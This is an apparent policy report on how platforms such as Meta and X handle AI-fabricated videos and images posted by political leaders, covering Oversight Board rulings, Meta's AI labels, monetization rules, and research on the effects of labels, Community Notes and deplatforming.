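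A criminal court might well acquit. Faith4Rights' *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), a guide to the test, says a statement must meet all six factors to be a crime, and here intent and likelihood are open to dispute. A platform needs less proof to take down a post. Kaye argued that companies should consider the same factors but need not apply them as a court would. On that basis, X had good reason to remove the clip. The same images from an account with 50 followers could still have broken its rules, but the speaker's status and the extent of the speech, the second and fifth factors, would have weighed much less in favor of removal.

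Alt News could not establish whether X or the party took the video down, though Scroll.in reported that the party deleted it. It is therefore unclear whether X considered a public-interest exception. An exception would have been more likely if reviewers had treated the clip as hateful conduct rather than a threat of violence.

### What AI changes

Leaders and parties published invented scenes before AI. In 2020, for example, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry published an invented picture of an Australian soldier. Supporters of stricter rules argue that AI makes the problem worse in three ways.

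AI tools have made propaganda videos cheaper to produce. A writer for BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, typed a few stereotypes into AI tools and received videos in less than a minute. The tools didn't flag the requests or label the results. National governments could always pay for professional propaganda, so the lower cost matters most because it helps local parties and lets anyone produce more fakes.

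AI also lets a leader supply apparent evidence for a claim. Before, a president who announced a strike that had not happened could offer only words, and people could ask for pictures. Trump's Kharg Island post included the pictures. The video of the strike on Evin prison was harder to challenge because the strike was real and only the footage was doubtful.

Third, people turn to official accounts when they doubt a picture. If an anonymous hoaxer claims that the US has carried out a strike, reporters can check with the US government. If the government is the source of the fake, as with the Kharg video, that check fails when people most need it. Internet shutdowns leave people with even fewer ways to check. WITNESS, the human rights group that analyzed the Evin footage, told the Oversight Board that blackouts during the 2025 war had created gaps that misleading AI content could quickly fill.

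The loss of trust also harms people with authentic evidence. On February 28, 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed around 170 people, at least 110 of them schoolchildren, according to Iranian authorities. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, but verification showed it was authentic. Victims of the strike had to prove that their losses were real. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Iran's government had itself long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication.

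### Misleading people is not enough to justify removal

The Rabat factors concern incitement to hatred, so they don't cover most false reports of attacks. A rule against those reports needs another justification. That they mislead people is not enough under the three-part test, because preventing deception is not on the treaty's list of legitimate aims.

The Oversight Board applied this principle to a fake war video in March 2026. During the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted AI-generated footage of devastation in the Israeli city of Haifa, which drew more than 700,000 views. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, the Board found that Meta did not have to remove the post, because it was unlikely to contribute to imminent violence or physical harm. But the Board said the company should have applied its High Risk AI label, which Meta reserves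 for AI content with a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on an important matter.

The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, published in September 2026, ordered Meta to remove as hate speech a deepfake that misrepresented a Scottish local councillor's views on refugees. Most members thought that misinformation alone would have justified only a High Risk AI label. One minority would have removed the video for misinformation too, because the harm was grave and Meta rarely applies such labels. Another minority did not consider the video hate speech and wanted a higher threshold for removing political speech.

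No leader posted either video, and the same rules could have led to a different result if one had. Residents of Haifa had little reason to act on a post from an unknown page run from the Philippines. If Israel's defense ministry had published the same footage, they might have fled along dangerous roads. The ministry's authority would have made physical harm more likely, and that risk is a legitimate ground for removal. But this reasoning applies only to fakes that people are likely to act on, so it would not justify removing a leader's false boast about a distant battle.

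In the OSCE's *2021 Joint Declaration on Politicians and Public Officials and Freedom of Expression* (2021), four international rapporteurs on free expression, from the UN and regional bodies in Europe, the Americas and Africa, told governments not to adopt general bans on false news. But they called for disciplinary measures against public officials who, acting in an official capacity, spread statements they know or should reasonably know to be false. ARTICLE 19's *Free speech rapporteurs* (2021) welcomed the declaration.

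The distinction supports holding leaders to stricter rules than private citizens, since the rapporteurs would punish an official for a falsehood that the law should let a private citizen tell. It would be easy to apply to the Kharg post, because a US president can find out whether American forces have attacked an island. It would be harder to apply to Israel's foreign minister, who may have believed the Evin clip was real. But the rapporteurs recommended that governments discipline officials, and asked companies only to state clearly when and how they would act on politicians' posts.

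### Opposition leaders and weaker states

Powerful people can use a strict rule against their critics. The Rabat experts found that authorities often failed to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws against minorities, a pattern they called apparently "pervasive." Two Indian cases mentioned earlier raise the same worry. A court ordered the removal of an opposition party's AI video of Modi's late mother within about a week, although the video was a harmless fantasy. The BJP's "Point blank shot" video stayed up long enough to reach a million people. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but opposition parties would have reason to fear a stricter rule.

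Companies may also be more willing to enforce their rules against leaders of weak governments than of strong ones. Facebook treated Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro more harshly than it had treated Trump before the Capitol riot, possibly because the United States can regulate Facebook and Venezuela has little power over it.

One answer is to base stricter treatment on control of the army, police or courts instead of fame. The Board's test, the degree of influence, could cover an exiled opposition leader with millions of followers. A test based on state power would exclude that leader and fits the argument better, because only people in government can offer their followers impunity. The Board also told Facebook to resist governments that wanted to silence their opponents, and to give these cases to specialists protected from political and economic pressure. Those safeguards would not stop a company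 from fearing the US government more than Venezuela's. Outsiders could at least detect unequal treatment if the company published each decision about a leader, which Meta does not do.

### Claims of censorship

Removing leaders from a platform also gives them a grievance. Axios' *Oversight Board upholds Trump's Facebook suspension* (2021) reports that Trump and his allies called the 2021 suspensions censorship and pushed for laws to punish the companies or limit their power to set rules. A leader who controls a legislature can act on that grievance, so a company that enforces its rules strictly may end up less free to enforce them.

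Defenders of equal rules reply that milder measures do not prevent this reaction. In India, Twitter came under government pressure merely for labeling a post. Defenders also argue that a published rule with fixed penalties is easier to defend than an improvised one. The Board's objection to Trump's indefinite suspension supports this. Clear rules let people check whether a company treated a leader as it treats everyone else, though they will not persuade the leader's most loyal supporters.

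### A narrower rule for fabricated events

Many of these objections are weaker if the stricter standard covers only fabricated events during wars, elections or outbreaks of ethnic violence. Such a rule might apply when a leader presents realistic synthetic media as a record of something that did not happen, and people could be harmed by acting on it before they see a correction. The Kharg video could qualify. "Trump Gaza" would not, since nobody could mistake it for a record of an event. The "Point blank shot" video would not qualify either, because viewers knew that Sarma had not shot anyone. It would still have to be handled under rules against incitement and hate speech.

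Some Oversight Board members have supported part of this idea, though they did not propose a special rule for leaders. In the Haifa case, they said a label was not enough and that limiting the reach of deceptive AI content would be proportionate in high-risk moments such as armed conflicts. They were concerned about both physical harm and people's access to the information they need to hold governments to account.

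Meta already decides when exceptional measures apply through its Crisis Policy Protocol, which lets it designate a country and give moderators additional tools. It designated Iran at the start of the June 2025 war, but told the Board that this did not change its automated moderation. Six users had reported the Haifa video, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Board took up the case. The Board recommended that the protocol provide staff and resources to look for dangerous misinformation without waiting for outside partners to report it.

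Even a narrow rule could expand. Israel was still under Meta's crisis designation 20 months after it began in October 2023, so an emergency standard could become the normal one in a country with a long conflict. A company would also need to establish that footage was fabricated before removing it. If Meta had acted on the first accusations that the Minab photograph was fake, it would have removed authentic evidence of a strike that killed children.

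## The case for leaving posts up with labels and limited reach

When a leader posts a fabricated video, the platform must decide whether to remove it, whether to label it, whether to recommend it to people who don't follow the leader, and whether to let anyone earn money from it. A newsworthiness exemption protects the post from removal, but the platform can still label the video or stop recommending it. Supporters of this approach would leave up most fabricated posts by leaders but give leaders no special treatment on labels, recommendations, or earnings.

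Facebook's 2019 policy shielded politicians' statements from fact-checkers' labels and demotion as well as from removal. If a policy protected posts only from removal, a president could still publish a fake video of an air strike and reporters could still examine it, but people who came across it would see a notice that it was AI-generated.

The Oversight Board has developed this position in a series of rulings. When it announced its 2024 decision on an altered video of US President Joe Biden, co-chair Michael McConnell said that "political speech must be unwaveringly protected," including some false claims that do no demonstrable harm. He added that manipulated media posed special challenges. The Board also thought that Meta could use labels on a larger scale than fact-checks, whose coverage varies by language and market. During the June 2025 war, for example, Meta had fact-checkers in Israel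 but none in Iran.

### Meta's three AI labels

In its ruling on the fake Haifa video, the Oversight Board described three labels that Meta uses for manipulated media:

| Label | What triggers it | How a post gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Standard AI markers in the file, or the user's own disclosure | Automatically for still images; for video and audio, through disclosure or escalation |
| High Risk | A particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on an important matter, and reliable signs of digital creation or alteration | Only through escalation to in-house policy staff |
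| High Risk AI | The same conditions, and reliable signs that someone used AI | Only through escalation to in-house policy staff |

If a ministry posts an AI image of a bombed bridge, Meta's software may add the AI Info label without human review, because many image generators embed metadata that the software can read. Meta told the Board that it could not label video or audio this way, so it requires users to disclose realistic AI-made footage and sound. A ministry that wants people to believe its AI-made video has a strong reason not to disclose it. The image check is also easy to avoid, because some tools embed no metadata and users can strip it out.

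An undisclosed video therefore needs human review. User reports and automated systems can flag it to Meta, but ordinary moderators cannot apply either of the High Risk labels. Someone has to escalate the post to the in-house staff, who assess how likely it is to deceive people, whether the subject is important, and how good the evidence of alteration is. They can rely on news organizations or fact-checkers that give a technical basis for their findings, such as a detection model's result. Reuters' analysis of the Kharg Island video would probably have qualified.

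Meta told the Board that it can also penalize users who repeatedly fail to disclose AI use, but only when a case is escalated. It said it may reduce the distribution of their posts or temporarily suspend some account features. When the Board ruled in March 2026, Meta had not published the criteria. The only detailed public description of the labels was in the Board's decisions, so a government press office could not have looked up what would happen if it posted an undisclosed fake.

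None of the three labels led Meta to automatically demote a post or stop recommending it. A leader's labeled video could therefore still spread to millions of people through Meta's recommendations. Users who tried to share a labeled post might see a pop-up notice, which could discourage some of them.

### The Oversight Board's rulings

In the 2024 case, the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up the Biden video. Meta's rule still covered only AI-made videos, and this one had been edited without AI. The Board recommended that Meta label manipulated media. Meta responded that it would label more AI-generated content and make the labels more prominent, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board calls Meta's uneven AI moderation 'incoherent and unjustifiable'*.

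The article's title comes from a later ruling, in which the Board criticized Meta for applying its rules on manipulated media inconsistently. By then Meta had made labels its main response to such media, although it could not automatically apply them to the videos most likely to deceive people.

In 2025, the Board ruled on a video posted after former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte went before the International Criminal Court. The video paired protest footage with pro-Duterte chants, and about 100,000 users saw it. Meta's automated systems marked it as possible misinformation and reduced its visibility outside the United States, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. Fact-checkers had too many posts queued to review it, though fact-checkers in the Philippines had rated some similar videos false.

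In *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, the Oversight Board agreed that the video could stay up but found that Meta should have given it a High Risk label, because it could deceive users about an important matter during a political crisis. Meta had limited the video's reach without adding a label, so the people who saw it got no warning. The Board also called on Meta to explain its labels publicly and give fact-checkers better tools.

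In the Haifa case, Meta did not add a label either. Six users reported the video nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not send it to a human reviewer. Another system put it in a queue for fact-checkers on June 15, 2025, the day it appeared, but the fact-checkers never got to it. Once the Board took up the case, Meta's policy staff decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant or urgent.

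The Board rejected that reason. It said Meta should have corrected its mistake as soon as the Board raised it. In its own research, the Board had found several versions of the video circulating weeks later, none of them labeled. It also thought Meta had missed clear warning signs. The page had 161,000 followers, posed as a news source and put the words "Live now" over the footage at a time when missiles were falling on Haifa. Unrealistic white birds flew through the scene, and the news agency Agence France-Presse had debunked a very similar video.

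The Board considered a High Risk AI label proportionate because it was much less intrusive than removal. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that Meta responded that it would apply a label. By then, almost nine months had passed since the video appeared. Meta had also removed the original, because the Board's questions had led it to disable the accounts of three people who ran the page.

Meta gave its formal response to the Board's seven recommendations on May 8, 2026. Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, summarized it from the Board's side as one of its co-chairs:

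- Meta declined to write a separate Community Standard for AI-generated content.
- It said its existing procedures already met the recommendation not to depend on outside partners to find dangerous misinformation in a crisis.
- It said it had partly implemented three recommendations, on detection tools, on watermarks and provenance data for its own AI tools' output, and on showing provenance data to users.
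- It was still assessing whether it could use the High Risk labels more often and publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI.

The last item matters most for leaders' posts, because a government that intends to deceive won't label its own video. Mansour noted that Meta had kept a few earlier recommendations under assessment for more than two years. He also credited Meta with fully or partly implementing 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021.

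The September 2026 ruling on the Scottish councillor concerned a post with a much smaller audience. The video and the album it appeared in drew just over 5,000 views. The councillor and another user reported it, but no human at Meta reviewed it before the case reached the Board. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026), Meta then declined to label it because no election or crisis was imminent, few people had engaged with it, and it seemed to be satire that reversed her known position. Meta did not penalize the user who posted it for failing to disclose the use of AI.

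A majority of the Oversight Board favored a High Risk AI label and found Meta's reasons about timing and reach "unconvincing." One minority preferred the milder AI Info label and opposed demoting the video, which it saw as a familiar kind of political satire. The majority asked Meta to use High Risk labels in more situations, do more to limit the spread of deceptive AI content, increase penalties for accounts that repeatedly share it, and publish more data on when it applies AI labels.

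The Board made nine recommendations across two cases, this one and one about a young Muslim campaigner, and Meta had 60 days to respond (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). That period ended in mid-November. On the day of the rulings, Meta promised in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) to comply with the campaigner decision within seven days and to answer the recommendations after reviewing them.

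### How misleading a video must be to get a label

Meta gives a High Risk label only when the risk of deception is "particularly high," but European fact-checkers want a lower threshold. They argued for one in a dispute over an eight-second AI video that appeared to show Péter Magyar, the leader of Hungary's Tisza party, in a rage. Meta left the video up without a label because it seemed "intended for comedic effect," according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026). The Oversight Board took up the case in April 2026.

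The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026), which includes the Hungarian outlet Lakmusz, told the Board that Meta should add a label whenever there is a reasonable risk that content could materially deceive a significant part of the public. It would apply this test to realistic footage of events that could have happened. The network put the Magyar video in that category even though his gestures were exaggerated and the voice did not sound like his. It said that many people watch such videos briefly, for instance while scrolling on the metro, and may not notice these signs.

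EFCSN also rejected two of the reasons Meta gave in the councillor case. It argued that satire should not be exempt from labelling, because a label does not spoil a joke and ridicule is an effective way to campaign. It wanted Meta to label content regardless of how close an election was, because deceptive videos affect public debate all year. Some Hungarian creators disclosed their use of AI only at the end of a long caption, where many users would never see it, so EFCSN wanted Meta to put a more visible label on the video itself.

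The two thresholds would give different results for some of Trump's posts. The Kharg video would qualify under either. The AI image of Robert De Niro in a pro-Trump shirt would probably meet EFCSN's test because it looked realistic and showed something that could have happened. But Meta might not consider an actor's supposed switch to supporting Trump important enough. The "Trump Gaza" video would fail both tests because it is obviously unreal.

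A lower threshold has two drawbacks. First, if Meta put the same notice on an obvious parody and a fake bombing, viewers would learn that both were AI-generated but not that one was dangerous. Meta could avoid this by using AI Info for the parody and keeping High Risk AI for the bombing, much as the minority in the councillor case suggested. Second, until labeling can be automated reliably, a lower threshold mostly means more work for the same in-house staff. EFCSN said that automatic labeling could work on a large scale at almost no extra cost per post, but conceded that it knew of no technology that could yet do this reliably.

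### Limiting reach and revenue

Some Board members thought a label on the Haifa video was not enough unless Meta also limited its reach. By September 2026 the Board had adopted part of this view. It recommended that Meta demote content with a "high risk" label and make users click through a warning before they see AI-generated content, according to Bot Mutiny, which cited the Guardian.

X already takes a similar approach, but only with officials' posts that break its rules and are exempted from removal. A deceptive video that the rules allow can keep its full reach, so an official may face stricter limits on an exempted post than on a fake that needed no exemption.

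On December 2, 2026, Meta adopted a policy of limiting the reach of unlabeled AI-generated content on Facebook (Hutchinson, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, 2026). Realistic AI images, video and audio may now become ineligible for recommendation on Facebook and Instagram if they lack an "AI content" label, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). Meta also extended its disclosure requirement to photorealistic still images, and the change took effect immediately.

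Meta's new penalty for missing labels gives government press offices a reason to disclose AI, which they lacked when Meta imposed penalties only after repeated failures. The Board, by contrast, wants Meta to demote deceptive videos that carry a High Risk label. Under Meta's rule, a leader who disclosed that a fake battle scene was AI-generated could avoid the penalty even if the caption presented the battle as real. Meta also has to detect an undisclosed video before it can limit its reach, and detection was the weak point in the Haifa case.

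Money is a separate incentive. The fake Haifa page was eligible to earn money through Meta's Stars program until Meta removed it. On March 3, 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing program for 90 days for posting AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI, and would permanently remove repeat offenders from the program. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) described the policy as X's first AI disclosure requirement and reported that X finds violations through Community Notes or metadata from AI tools.

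This rule poses little risk to most leaders because it applies only to accounts enrolled in the program. A foreign minister who posts a fake air strike to influence public opinion loses nothing if the account earns no money from X. The rule also covers only video. It would not have applied to the still images of destroyed Iranian targets that the White House account shared in May 2026, whether or not the account was enrolled. It also does not cover fabricated scenes of arrests or protests.

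The rule can still affect how leaders' fakes spread. An influencer who earns money on X and reposts a video like the Kharg clip without disclosing AI could lose that income, while the leader who first published it would face no penalty. Meta's branded content policy also bars officials, candidates and parties from using paid political content, as EFCSN noted. The Magyar video came from an influencer associated with Megafon, a network that promotes Hungary's Fidesz party, and EFCSN asked the Board to examine whether anyone had paid for such posts. It acknowledged that the ban is hard to enforce because business arrangements often aren't public. A party that pays an influencer can therefore benefit from a fake without putting its own account at risk.

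### Labels on a leader's own posts

None of the Oversight Board's rulings on the Biden, Duterte, Haifa and councillor videos concerned a post by a leader. The clearest precedent for labeling a leader's post is the "manipulated media" label Twitter put on Trump's edited video of two toddlers in June 2020, but that label covered any deceptive editing, not just AI. It is less clear whether a platform has put an AI label on a sitting leader's post. The figures the Board requested from Meta would not settle this, because it asked for the number of High Risk labels in each quarter of 2026 but not for a breakdown by type of account.

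A government might respond to a label by putting pressure on the platform, as India's did with Twitter in 2021. A president's supporters could also see a label as a sign that the company is taking sides, especially if it did not label similar posts by the opposition. The AI Info label is easier to defend because it only describes how someone made the image. To apply a High Risk AI label, Meta's staff must also decide that the president's post could seriously deceive the public, and critics can dispute that judgment even if they accept that the image is fake.

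Meta could reduce this problem by basing more labels on metadata and disclosure, and by applying the same published rule to every account. But the leaders most likely to deceive people would then be the least likely to get a label. Community Notes would also keep the company from having to decide, but a president's supporters and opponents may be slow to agree on a note.

A label helps most while people are still deciding what to believe, so speed is important. Reuters cast doubt on the Kharg video within hours, but a label from Meta would also have required someone to escalate the post and policy staff to approve it. Limiting a video's reach while reviewers check it would give them more time. Some of Meta's systems outside the United States already do this with suspected misinformation, but its US users do not have this protection. The existing systems would therefore do little to slow a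 fake that a US president aimed at Americans.

Temporary limits could also do harm if Meta mistakenly slowed the spread of real footage of an attack that a president had posted to warn people in danger. That would do less damage than removal, because the president's followers could still find the video and news outlets could link to it. Limits would also be less effective against a leader with a large following than against an obscure page that depends on recommendations.

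Labels can also miss copies of a post. Meta extends a fact-checker's rating only to identical or nearly identical posts, and the Board thought the text over the Haifa video might have been enough to prevent a match. The Board wanted Meta to extend ratings to a wider range of similar videos. But broader matching could also catch a journalist's video that shows the fake to debunk it, so Meta would need to check how each copy presents the footage. A label on a leader's Facebook post also doesn't help people who see a screen recording of the post on another platform.

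Finally, people who often see AI labels may assume that anything without one is real, an effect that experiments have tested. That would help leaders who don't disclose their use of AI, particularly in video, since viewers may not know that Meta's automatic check covers only still images. But labeling more posts on weak evidence could help people dismiss authentic pictures, such as the photograph of the graves in Minab.

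## What labels, removals and leaders' false claims do to beliefs and behaviour

People who want to keep leaders' posts up expect viewers to recognise a fabricated post as fake, or critics to correct it, while those who want stricter rules expect such posts to do harm before anyone can correct them. Supporters of labels expect them to change what viewers believe. Researchers have tested parts of all these expectations, but mostly with posts that did not come from leaders.

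### AI labels and belief

For *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. They used AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Each participant saw one social media post, with or without a label. One post claimed that Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest in New York, and another that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Participants rated how likely they were to share the post, did unrelated tasks, and then rated how much they believed the claim.

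Labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in October and 0.25 in December. If the answers followed a bell curve, 40% to 42% of the people who saw a label would believe the claim more than the typical person who saw none, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The effect is probably smaller in everyday use, because people scrolling through a feed pay less attention than participants who had only one post to look at, and even some of those participants overlooked the label.

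Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts each. Half the claims were true, and half the images were AI-generated. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw some labels on the wrong posts. When a false claim came with an AI image, participants rejected the claim 82.1% of the time without a label and 84.9% of the time with one.

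The label therefore changed the answer in about three cases out of 100, partly because participants believed fewer than one in five of these claims even without labels. But the researchers had blurred the account names and avoided clearly partisan posts. A picture of a burning oil terminal might persuade many more people if it came from a president who can order air strikes.

### How the wording matters

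Some labels describe how someone made an image, while others warn that it could mislead. Researchers call these process-based and harm-based labels. Wittenberg and colleagues compared several versions with unlabeled posts:

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---:|
| AI-generated | October | −0.14 |
| Manipulated | October | −0.27 |
| False | October | −0.23 |
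| Altered, and could mislead | December | −0.28 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead | December | −0.34 |

In October, the "manipulated" label reduced belief significantly more than the "AI-generated" label did. The difference between the "false" and "AI-generated" labels was too small to rule out chance. In the December experiment, information about AI and a warning about deception each reduced belief, but neither strengthened the other's effect.

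The difference was clearer for sharing. A label that mentioned only AI had no significant effect on people's willingness to share, like or comment on a post in either experiment. In October, the other labels made people less willing to share or like it. People reported only what they intended to do, since they couldn't share the posts. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labeling under EU law, cites other research that found AI labels do reduce engagement, and points out that this could discourage people from disclosing their use of AI.

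Meta's AI Info label is process-based, so these results suggest it would do little to stop people from sharing a leader's fake. Meta's staff may choose the High Risk AI label because a post could deceive people, but that label might do more than AI Info only if its wording tells viewers about the risk.

### Effects on true posts and unlabeled fakes

Labels also affected belief in posts other than AI-generated fakes. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people who saw labels in the series were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. They seemed to take a label as a sign that a claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true.

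To measure how well participants told true claims from false ones, the researchers calculated a score called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that a participant believed, and F is the share of false claims they believed. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who believed true and false claims equally often would score zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. This difference was barely statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the labels made people's judgment worse, but the labels clearly did not improve it overall.

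This matters for manipulated media made without AI. A defense minister could post a real photograph of an old explosion and claim it showed last night's air strike. Viewers used to seeing AI labels might trust the photograph more because it would not have one. If an authentic photograph, such as the one of the graves in Minab, were wrongly labeled as AI-generated, viewers might trust it less.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect on unlabeled images. They showed twelve Instagram-style posts to 877 people in Germany, some of whom saw "AI-generated" labels and some "Misleading" labels. Seeing labels made unlabeled images seem slightly more authentic, but this effect was only about one-fifth as large as a label's effect on the image that carried it.

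A small effect of this kind can still matter if platforms miss most fakes. If people saw every fake equally often, and the ratio stayed at one to five however many labels they saw, a platform would have to label more than one in six fakes for the labels to do more good than harm. The ratio probably changes, because people who rarely see labels have less reason to draw conclusions from their absence. But the calculation shows why labelling only the fakes that leaders disclose is risky.

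Experiments with text also found that labels could reduce belief in true information. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reported that readers in the United States and the United Kingdom distrusted labeled headlines, even those that were true or written by a person, because they assumed that AI had produced the whole article. In China, Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang asked 433 people to rate eight posts about food safety and disease. Labels made people trust accurate posts less and false ones more, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. The increased trust in false posts conflicts with the experiments on images, so findings about text may not apply to a leader's video.

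### Persuasion and warnings

People can know that a message is AI-generated and still find it persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The labels did not significantly change how persuasive the message was. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

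These messages were written arguments, and a reader can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it. The same may be true of the "Trump Gaza" video. A viewer who already knows the resort does not exist learns nothing from an AI label, and can still finish the video thinking the plan sounds attractive.

Fake recordings of a person are a harder case, because the video is supposed to be evidence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Participants watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to a crime or a moral transgression, and some were warned beforehand that it was fake. The video still influenced people who had seen the warning. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports another experiment, which used a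 deepfake of a witness accusing someone of a crime. Giving viewers further reasons to doubt the witness did not make the warning more effective.

The participants had no prior opinion of the people in these videos, but most Americans already have an opinion of Chuck Schumer. The results still suggest that a prominent label on Trump's video of Schumer insulting his own party would not fully undo its effect.

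### Community Notes

Unlike an AI label, a Community Note can tell readers what is wrong with a post. However, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the program, cites a finding that 91% of posts with proposed notes had none that reached "helpful" status, which a note needs to be shown.

That figure covers all kinds of accounts, so the rate for politicians could be higher or lower. According to the review, contributors are more likely to write notes on posts by people who are often fact-checked. Many leaders fit that description. But a president's supporters and opponents may not agree on a note, even one about whether a strike took place.

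People usually share a post less once a community note appears on it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimated that a note reduced the later growth in reposts by 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. Notes prevented an average of 312 reposts for a post with a single video, compared with 137 for a post with only text. They also had a larger effect on posts that people had already shared widely, so they may be useful on posts by leaders with large followings.

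Estimates of the effect of notes vary considerably. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites an analysis by Chuai and colleagues that found notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, and a later one by the same group that found no effect on engagement. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) cites a study run on the platform itself that found a reduction in reposts of up to 34%. Timing is one reason the results differ. A note can reduce only the sharing that happens after it appears, so a large effect on later reposts may make little difference to the total. A very late note may even draw attention back to a post that people had stopped sharing.

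A note also carries little penalty for the person who posted the falsehood. X and Meta do not automatically reduce the reach of a post with a note, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), which also cites evidence that accounts can gain followers after receiving one. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* found that followers mostly stay. A leader therefore has little reason to fear losing their audience over a note.

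### Trump's labeled and blocked tweets

The most detailed data on a sitting leader's posts come from Trump's last weeks on Twitter in his first term. Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation*, followed the 1,149 political tweets he posted between November 1, 2020, and January 8, 2021. Twitter labelled 303, took no action on 830 and blocked 16, either by putting them behind its public-interest notice, which disabled retweets, or by making Trump delete them.

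Labeled tweets spread further and for longer than tweets without labels, but this does not show that the labels failed or that they backfired by drawing attention to the tweets. Twitter labeled tweets because of their content, and many contained the claim that Trump's opponents had stolen the election. His supporters might have shared such claims more than his other tweets even without labels. To measure the labels' effect, researchers would need to know how far the same tweets would have spread without them, which might have been even further.

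Retweets also do not measure belief. Some people may have seen the label, doubted the claim and shared the tweet anyway, or shared it to criticize Trump. *The Impact of Twitter Labels on Misinformation Spread and User Engagement* (Papakyriakopoulos and Goodmann, 2022) examined labels on Trump's election tweets by type. According to a summary by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the study found no overall effect on engagement, but labels that explained the issue could reduce it. Twitter did not assign those labels at random either.

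The effect of blocking is easier to establish. Twitter disabled the retweet button within about an hour, and retweets then stopped almost completely. Before that, the blocked tweets were spreading faster than the others, which suggests Twitter was acting on tweets that were already unusually popular.

That popularity may also explain why people posted the text or screenshots of the blocked tweets on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit more often than those of Trump's other tweets. On Reddit, these copies appeared in communities with more than five times as many subscribers, but on Instagram they received the fewest likes and comments. Sanderson and colleagues could not tell whether people copied the tweets because Twitter had blocked them or because they were more interesting to begin with. The study included only 16 blocked tweets, so a few very popular ones could also have determined the averages.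 Still, people could see the president's claims on other platforms even though Twitter had blocked them.

### Removing accounts

Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the Capitol riot, including Trump's. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) used a panel of more than 500,000 active users to compare people who had followed the removed accounts with people who had not, before January 6 and after January 12. Misinformation circulated less on Twitter after the removals, and people who had followed the removed accounts tended to share less of it.

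The comparison cannot fully separate the effects of the removals from those of other events that week. The riot may have made some of Trump's followers less willing to repeat claims about a stolen election, and it probably affected them more than non-followers. Facebook and YouTube suspended him at about the same time. Part of the decline was unavoidable, since nobody could retweet an account that no longer existed. Because Twitter removed so many accounts at once, the study cannot show what removing Trump's account alone would have done.

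Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, studied how the users who remained on Twitter changed. They had surveyed Twitter users around the 2020 election and collected tweets from 1,778 of their accounts over two years. They estimated each person's politics from the news sites they linked to, and compared the results with those of similar Reddit accounts. Immediately after the removals, the Twitter users shared more ideologically extreme sources, comparable to moving from the Washington Post to HuffPost. Over the following year they moved back toward the center.

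The Reddit accounts did not show the same pattern, which suggests that the riot and the news were not the only causes. But Reddit had different users and rules, so it was not a true control group. By April 2022, 443 of the 1,778 Twitter accounts were inactive, and conservatives were more likely to have left. Such departures can make a platform look more moderate even if no one's views have changed.

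Another study, *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, tracked posts about COVID-19 vaccines. After the removals, the odds that content came from a community of right-wing American leaders, which had included Trump's account, fell to 14% of what earlier data predicted. Part of that decline later reversed.

These three studies of account removals support the claim that suspending a leader along with thousands of allies can reduce misinformation on one platform, at least for a time. They do not show what happens when a platform removes one video and leaves the leader's account active, which lets the leader complain about the removal to the same followers.

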